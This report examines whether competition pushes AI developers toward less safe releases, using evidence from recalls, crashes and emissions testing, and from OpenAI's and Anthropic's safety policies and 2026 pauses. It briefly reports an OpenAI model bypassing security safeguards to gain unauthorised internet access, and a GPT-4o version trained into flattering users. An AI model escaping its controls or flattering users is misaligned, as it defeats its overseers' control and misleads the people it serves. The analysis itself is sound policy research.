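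*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little reliable evidence of losses, either for the recalling companies or for their competitors. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014. It found that the recalling companies lost value, while their rivals' shares rose in the short term. The effects varied between industries, so an average over all recalls may be a poor guide to any one of them.

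Air crashes help to explain why. Bosch, Eckard and Singal, in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), compared other airlines by how much their routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. Airlines with more overlap did better after a crash than those with less, as we would expect if some passengers switched airlines while others flew less. Fear of flying could hurt both groups equally, but only airlines on the same routes could pick up the passengers who still wanted to travel.

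Competitors did much worse after the toy recalls of 2007. American regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, mostly because of lead, and almost all the toys with lead came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found that the types of toy that were recalled lost more Christmas sales than other types. Sales of toys for infants and preschool children also fell by about a quarter at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Parents could not test a toy for lead in a shop, and another brand was little reassurance if its toys came from the same country and perhaps a similar factory.

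Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which became public in 2015, both helped and hurt other German carmakers. Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and pollute less during them. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann et al.) estimated that the scandal reduced the American sales growth of other German carmakers by about 9 percentage points. Some buyers moved from Volkswagen to BMW or Mercedes-Benz, but more people seem to have lost confidence in German cars, and some turned against diesel.

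Nationality also mattered in ordinary car recalls. The blog post *How product recalls harm rivals too (thanks to social media)* describes research in which a Toyota recall hurt Nissan and Honda much more than American brands, and a Japanese company's recall could even help Chrysler. Recalls by market leaders affected rivals more than recalls by smaller companies did. The failure of a leading AI company may therefore give a challenger more customers to win, but also make people more distrustful of the challenger.

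In these cases, whether a company's failure helps or hurts its competitors depends mostly on what customers think they have in common with it. A rival gains if it offers a close substitute and customers have some reason to believe it doesn't share the fault. In aviation, a close substitute is another flight on the same route, perhaps with a different aircraft and different mechanics. In AI, the closest substitutes are often systems built by similar methods, so the companies best placed to attract unhappy customers may also be the ones customers trust least after the failure.

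Most share-price studies cover only a few days, so they cannot establish a lasting gain. In *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, Stern offers evidence of a longer effect in the American medical device industry. A company's own recalls slowed its development of new products, while competitors' recalls sped it up. A recall takes engineers away from new work and gives rivals an opportunity. This supports the claim that companies gain when a rival fails, but it also suggests that one company's failure could make another hurry.

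### Cruise and Waymo

In 2023 Cruise and Waymo were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Alphabet owned Waymo. That August a state regulator allowed both to charge for rides at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. The state's motor vehicle department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

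Waymo kept its permits and grew from about 10,000 rides a week in the spring of 2023 to 100,000 by August 2024. This looks like a clear case of one AI company gaining from another's failure, and better testing might have prevented that failure.

But in May 2023, five months before the accident, Waymo had said it expected its rides to grow tenfold by the following summer. It then grew roughly as it had planned to when Cruise was still competing. Waymo also expanded in cities where Cruise had never been a serious competitor. Cruise's departure probably made it easier for Waymo to find passengers in San Francisco and removed a rival that might have held down prices, but the growth figures alone are not enough to tell how much this helped.

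Waymo was not a small challenger either. Its fleet was about the same size as Cruise's, and one of the world's richest companies backed it. A start-up with the same technology but less money might not have been able to add cars fast enough to benefit.

The regulator influenced the outcome more than customers did. It suspended one company's permits and left the other's in place, which limited the harm to the second company. After the toy recalls, Congress instead passed a safety law in 2008 covering the whole industry. Chatbot makers usually don't need a permit that a regulator could suspend after a failure, so a rival has to win the failed company's customers one at a time.

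### What competition did to safety

Vehicle emissions testing provides unusually direct evidence for the racing claim, because researchers can count both the competitors and the results. In New York State, drivers can choose which private garage tests their car for pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

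Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution. Competition therefore rewarded the garages for giving customers something that harmed everyone else. It could also reward an AI developer whose system helps users do things that competing systems refuse to help with, as some of Grok's users seem to have wanted. Outside firms that test AI systems for developers would be even more like the garages, if a developer can hire a more lenient firm next time.

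The study is weaker evidence about failures that hurt the customer. A driver whose brakes might fail has good reason to prefer a strict mechanic, and a business whose AI agent might delete its files has similar reason to prefer a careful developer.

Aviation is closer to that second case, because passengers and crew suffer most in a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman, in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), found that a serious accident lowered the value of an airline's shares by about 1 percent on average, a loss much smaller than the accident's cost to society. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and the evidence that they reacted afterwards was weak. So even when a failure kills customers, the fear of losing other customers may give a company too little reason to be careful.

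Financial pressure also seems to affect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to precede higher accident rates, especially at smaller airlines. This fits the argument that a company short of money has less to lose and less to spend on maintenance. Competition can reduce profits, but it doesn't always do so. The accident rate of American airlines kept falling after deregulation increased competition, though federal safety rules stayed in place and aircraft were improving.

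AI developers complicate the comparison because they can make large losses without running short of money. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was losing far more than Anthropic but ended the third quarter of 2026 with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Rose's result would be more worrying for a developer whose investors had stopped funding its losses.

### How far AI resembles these industries

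Unsafe AI releases can harm outsiders, as lax emissions testing does. The toy recalls are also a fair comparison, because most users can't inspect an AI system for hidden faults, just as parents couldn't test a toy for lead.

Air crashes are different because public investigators usually find the cause and publish it. If a mechanic at one airline fitted the wrong part, passengers have no reason to avoid other airlines. AI failures have no such routine investigation, and developers often control the records an investigator would need. Customers may then blame all AI for one company's mistake, or believe a company that says a problem affects only its rival when its own products have it too.

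Repairs are also much faster in AI. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while a carmaker may wait months for owners to bring in their cars. A quick repair gives customers less time to leave and may reduce the developer's losses, which weakens the incentive to find faults before release. Models that anyone can download are the exception, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

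An airline passenger can choose a different carrier for the next trip and lose little more than loyalty points. A company that has built its software around one AI model may need to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain staff before it can switch. Evidence from industries where switching is easy may therefore overstate how many business customers an AI developer would lose after a failure, though not how many casual users would switch to another app.

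## Release decisions since 2024: company documents and insider accounts

AI developers mostly decide in private when a system is ready for release, whereas crash investigators and vehicle inspectors leave public records. Outsiders learn about these release decisions from company policies, published test results, employees who speak under their own names and anonymous sources in the press, listed here roughly from most to least reliable.

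Companies' safety policies are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. They still come first here because anyone can read the conditions and compare versions. An executive who explains a decision can choose the most flattering reason, but if a company adds an exception for careless competitors to its safety rules, competition has evidently affected those rules. Outsiders can't tell from a policy whether staff follow it, though. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, said there were "no meaningful assurances" that they do.

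### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The Post's report covered GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to use a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. Three people told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

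OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in a week. A representative of the team that ran them, who also spoke anonymously, said that the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough. In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

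Both sides agree about the week, so it is well established despite the anonymous sources, but they dispute how much it mattered. Even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and they objected mainly to how casually the company had treated its own procedure.

Two former employees made similar complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". Neither man mentioned a competitor in these remarks, and the Post does not report why OpenAI chose May. A company without rivals can also set a launch date and refuse to move it, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI rushed than that competition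 caused it to rush.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares the new period, sometimes less than a week, with six months for GPT-4, and links the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. A current tester said the company should be more cautious at this point, not less.

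The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. The six months spent on GPT-4 included safety research and improvements to the model, while the week spent on GPT-4o covered only the evaluations for catastrophic risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had saved time.

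OpenAI was also releasing models more often. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases six a year after one week each, for a total of 6 weeks of testing. If each model differs only slightly from the last and most tests run automatically, the company may find just as many problems. But if one of the six is much more capable than the last, a week may be too short to notice what has changed. Competition could still have caused the shorter tests if it caused the more frequent releases.

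Two other complaints were about what OpenAI tested, and faster computers would not fix either problem. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran some tests on *checkpoints*, intermediate versions of models that it then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI had also given GPT-4o extra training to see whether it would do better at a biological task, but the safety report on the more recent o3-mini gave no such result for newer models.

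METR, an outside organisation that tests models for OpenAI, said it had "relatively little time" to examine o3 before its release, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. It had spent longer on the earlier o1 model. METR's statement is more useful than another anonymous complaint because METR made it publicly about a company whose cooperation it needs.

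### Reports that came after the product

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025, before publishing its safety report on the tool. It did the same with the GPT-4.1 model on 14 April, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Customers and outside researchers therefore could not check the safety test results before people started using the products. OpenAI may still have finished the tests before each launch and written them up afterwards.

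The release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is better evidence, because OpenAI later published its own account of the decision. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

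OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in its models, but no test for it before release. The episode shows how a company can neglect its own rule when users seem happy. It fits the models of competition in which companies spend their effort on whatever wins customers. But OpenAI's account, as Georgetown Law quotes it, doesn't mention a competing product, and the company might have made the same mistake without one.

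### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI changed its rules for catastrophic risks the day after it launched GPT-4.1. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model has "High" capability, meaning that it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of threat, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

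The exception applies if another leading developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
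- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI defends the change by arguing that a careless release by another developer would increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It says it included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, mentions only rivals that release a dangerous system. The policy itself is slightly broader and also covers rivals that develop one.

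Suppose, for example, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable system that blocks 50 percent. Anyone OpenAI's system refuses can try the rival's. OpenAI could argue that blocking only 60 percent itself would add little danger, and its system would still block more than the rival's. This argument is weaker if the rival's system is less capable, or if attackers can learn more by using both. It is also weaker if several companies make it at once, because each may consider the danger it adds too small to matter.

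Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to remain more protective than the other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above the level of a third company that had no such rule.

A less prominent passage could affect decisions more often. When an internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The passage does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's model influenced the judgement.

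Georgetown Law summarises OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an announcement that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models, but this summary omits the framework's requirement for safeguards. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the document more strongly, saying that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

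The exception is good evidence that OpenAI expected competitors to affect its standards, but it isn't evidence that the company has lowered them for this reason. If OpenAI follows its own rule, outsiders will find out about any such change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised in September 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide. It would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If these were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the model if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until Anthropic's security was good enough.

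A footnote contained an exception to this promise, though people often describe the promise as unconditional. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote was in some ways looser than OpenAI's exception, because Anthropic could act before its rival had reached the threshold and did not have to remain more careful than the rival.

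In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund called it the most significant update so far. Anthropic now lists measures that it plans to take whatever other companies do, and separate recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. The table gives the new version's commitments about competitors. The last row describes a situation that the commitments do not cover.

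| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
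| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. The promises to delay in the first two rows do not apply to less capable models.

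The last row matters most for the racing claim, because the pressure to hurry is strongest in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic promises to wait when it is far ahead or when everyone else is careful, which is when waiting would hurt its competitive position least.

Anthropic's main defence is that one company cannot control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The argument resembles Polborn's model, in which the most reckless company determines the danger to everyone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

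Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models by then passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. The company added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could not meet the highest security standards alone, citing a RAND report that described the strictest of them as "currently not possible".

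These reasons are hard to separate from competition. A developer with no rivals could run a better test when results were unclear, or wait until strong enough security became possible. Waiting would still delay revenue, but the developer would not lose customers to another company.

The old promise had also been fairly easy to keep. Anthropic introduced the safeguards for its third safety level in May 2025 and reported that the cost was reasonable. It expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet, and changed the promise before reaching them. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause and careless ones continue, had not yet happened.

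In an online discussion of Anthropic's change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the original policy had presented itself as unconditional and called the move to a conditional one "massive". The footnote weakens this criticism but does not refute it, because the footnote was an exception that Anthropic might use, while the new policy's strongest promises depend on competitors from the start.

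Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It promised to maintain or improve its protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals did, and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in situations the table does not cover, and described this change as mostly a clarification. By July its policy was that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

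The new policy is some of the best evidence that competition makes AI releases less safe, because Anthropic changed a written rule and gave rivals as a reason. However, the policy concerns what the company would do with future models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic tested any particular model less.

### Pauses in 2026

In September 2026, however, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

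On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic was also increasing its safety spending while it waited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

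These decisions show that a leading developer can stop despite competition. But the racing claim would still be true if OpenAI or Anthropic would have waited longer without rivals.

OpenAI more likely paused for security than out of generosity. The company had a model that could get around its controls, and continuing might have led to another incident, with legal costs and more bad publicity. Both the chance of a failure (*p* in the earlier formula) and its cost (*F*) had become harder to ignore.

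Rivals kept working during the pause, and Anthropic had a strong new model on sale that autumn. The pause may have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue.

Anthropic's delay is the more interesting case because there was no emergency. The delay also set the company back less than it might seem, because it postponed the start of training rather than the sale of a finished product, and it continued smaller research projects that would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic could probably withstand a six-week delay because it had just raised $81.3 billion from its share sale, its revenue had passed OpenAI's earlier in the year, and OpenAI had recently paused too.

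Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to the article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. But a broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major stock index, so the rise does not reliably show what investors thought of the delay. Yahoo Finance, which UA.News cites, warned that a delay beyond January might affect the business in the second half of 2027.

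Anthropic also had commercial reasons for some of the work. Better security makes it harder for a competitor or a foreign government to steal a model. The company also markets itself to businesses as the careful choice, and a voluntary delay supports that reputation. The delay was real, but these motives are reasons to doubt that a developer without Anthropic's money or reputation would do the same.

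### Whether safeguards spread

Anthropic has argued that competition can also improve safety. In a *race to the top*, one developer introduces a safeguard and others feel pressure to match it. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would have this effect and now says it partly did, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's, which block requests for help with biological weapons.

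OpenAI's 2025 framework supports part of this account. In one footnote, OpenAI says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy. In another, it acknowledges that Meta's policy helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. These footnotes are better evidence of copying than similar policies alone would be, because OpenAI names the companies whose work it drew on.

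But governments were pushing developers in the same direction. More than a dozen companies had made safety commitments to the White House by 2024, and Anthropic wrote that its policy helped satisfy commitments to governments. If the same governments ask several companies for safety plans, the plans may look alike even if no company copies another.

By 2026, publishing a safety plan was no longer entirely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. New York had also passed a law. Anthropic says that the voluntary policies helped to inform these rules. If so, a few companies showed what was practical, and governments then required others to do it. A company can't drop a legal requirement when a rival becomes more dangerous, as it could a policy it had copied from another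 company.

The safety measures that spread also slowed companies relatively little, since a company can write a policy or add a filter without much delay. Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, and even then it does not promise to delay. There is much less evidence that developers copy safeguards that would set them back by months.

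Loopholes may also spread between companies, so similar policies aren't necessarily strict. By May 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both had exceptions for when rivals are careless. Anthropic's exception is in a footnote, and its list of changes doesn't mention adding that footnote in 2025. The footnote therefore probably came before OpenAI's exception, but this doesn't show that OpenAI copied it.

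A test of the argument began in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI quickly promised to do the same, perhaps because refusing would have looked bad. The value of both promises depends on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it.

### Proposals to slow down together

OpenAI's promise was part of a wider response to Amodei's 12 September essay calling for developers to slow down. Altman agreed almost at once. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. ABC News (2026) cautioned in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

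On 30 November Amodei proposed a way to do it through US federal law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work alongside company staff, as bank supervisors do in some banks.

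The other proposals would limit speed directly. Amodei wants the law to restrict AI systems that create more capable successors without human involvement. He also suggests slowing the most advanced models by either limiting the computing power companies use to improve them or forbidding companies to train or deploy models above a certain capability level without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second option and would let a regulator set the level. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm.

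Amodei also proposed that the law should stop companies from using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted on its own. The difference may partly reflect caution about a new experiment, but it also suggests how much longer a developer might be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too, which is the comparison needed to test the racing claim.

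Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want a limit on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show it had reliable safeguards for one level before moving to the next. The first check would be whether people could monitor the model and understand what it was doing.

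OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. This is a serious problem for a shared limit, because each company would need to know that the others were obeying it. The same weakness appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company that can hide its progress has more to gain from cheating.

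OpenAI also called for common standards so that companies that take longer over testing don't lose out to faster ones. In effect, OpenAI was acknowledging that *W*, the customers a company loses by waiting, affects the company's decisions. But UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's proposal is much more specific about enforcement.

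### Objections to a slowdown

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would protect it from competitors, which economists call *regulatory capture*. The charge gained support in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws.

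The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the charge. He argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while politicians and the public are debating AI openly. Businesses tend to lose influence when an issue attracts that much attention. His point is reasonable for the overall debate, but the details of a bill can still favour the companies that help to write it.

Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, suggested a simpler financial motive for slowing down. Each more capable model costs much more than the last, so leading developers could become profitable sooner if they all slowed down. If he is right, a joint slowdown would benefit the companies whether or not it made anyone safer. In the theoretical models, companies that coordinate their releases also earn more together than companies that race.

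Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the call for a slowdown, and President Trump was also sceptical of it. Nvidia sells the equipment that developers use to train models, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders. This is a reason for caution about Huang's view, just as Albergotti's argument is a reason for caution about Amodei's and Altman's.

Some people think the companies are doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards AI that improves itself. From his point of view, a six-week delay would do little to address the problem.

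A private agreement to slow down might also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a court might treat a joint pause as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such coordination would be lawful. A pause required by law would avoid this problem and would also apply to companies that had never agreed to slow down.

Lawmakers would still have to decide which companies to include. Amodei says the rules should apply only to developers whose models are the most powerful or close to it, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. But he does not specify a threshold. If it is low, start-ups and makers of open models will face the same costs as much richer companies, which could protect incumbents from challengers. The leaders would have less reason to support rules with a high threshold,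 because challengers could catch up while they wait.
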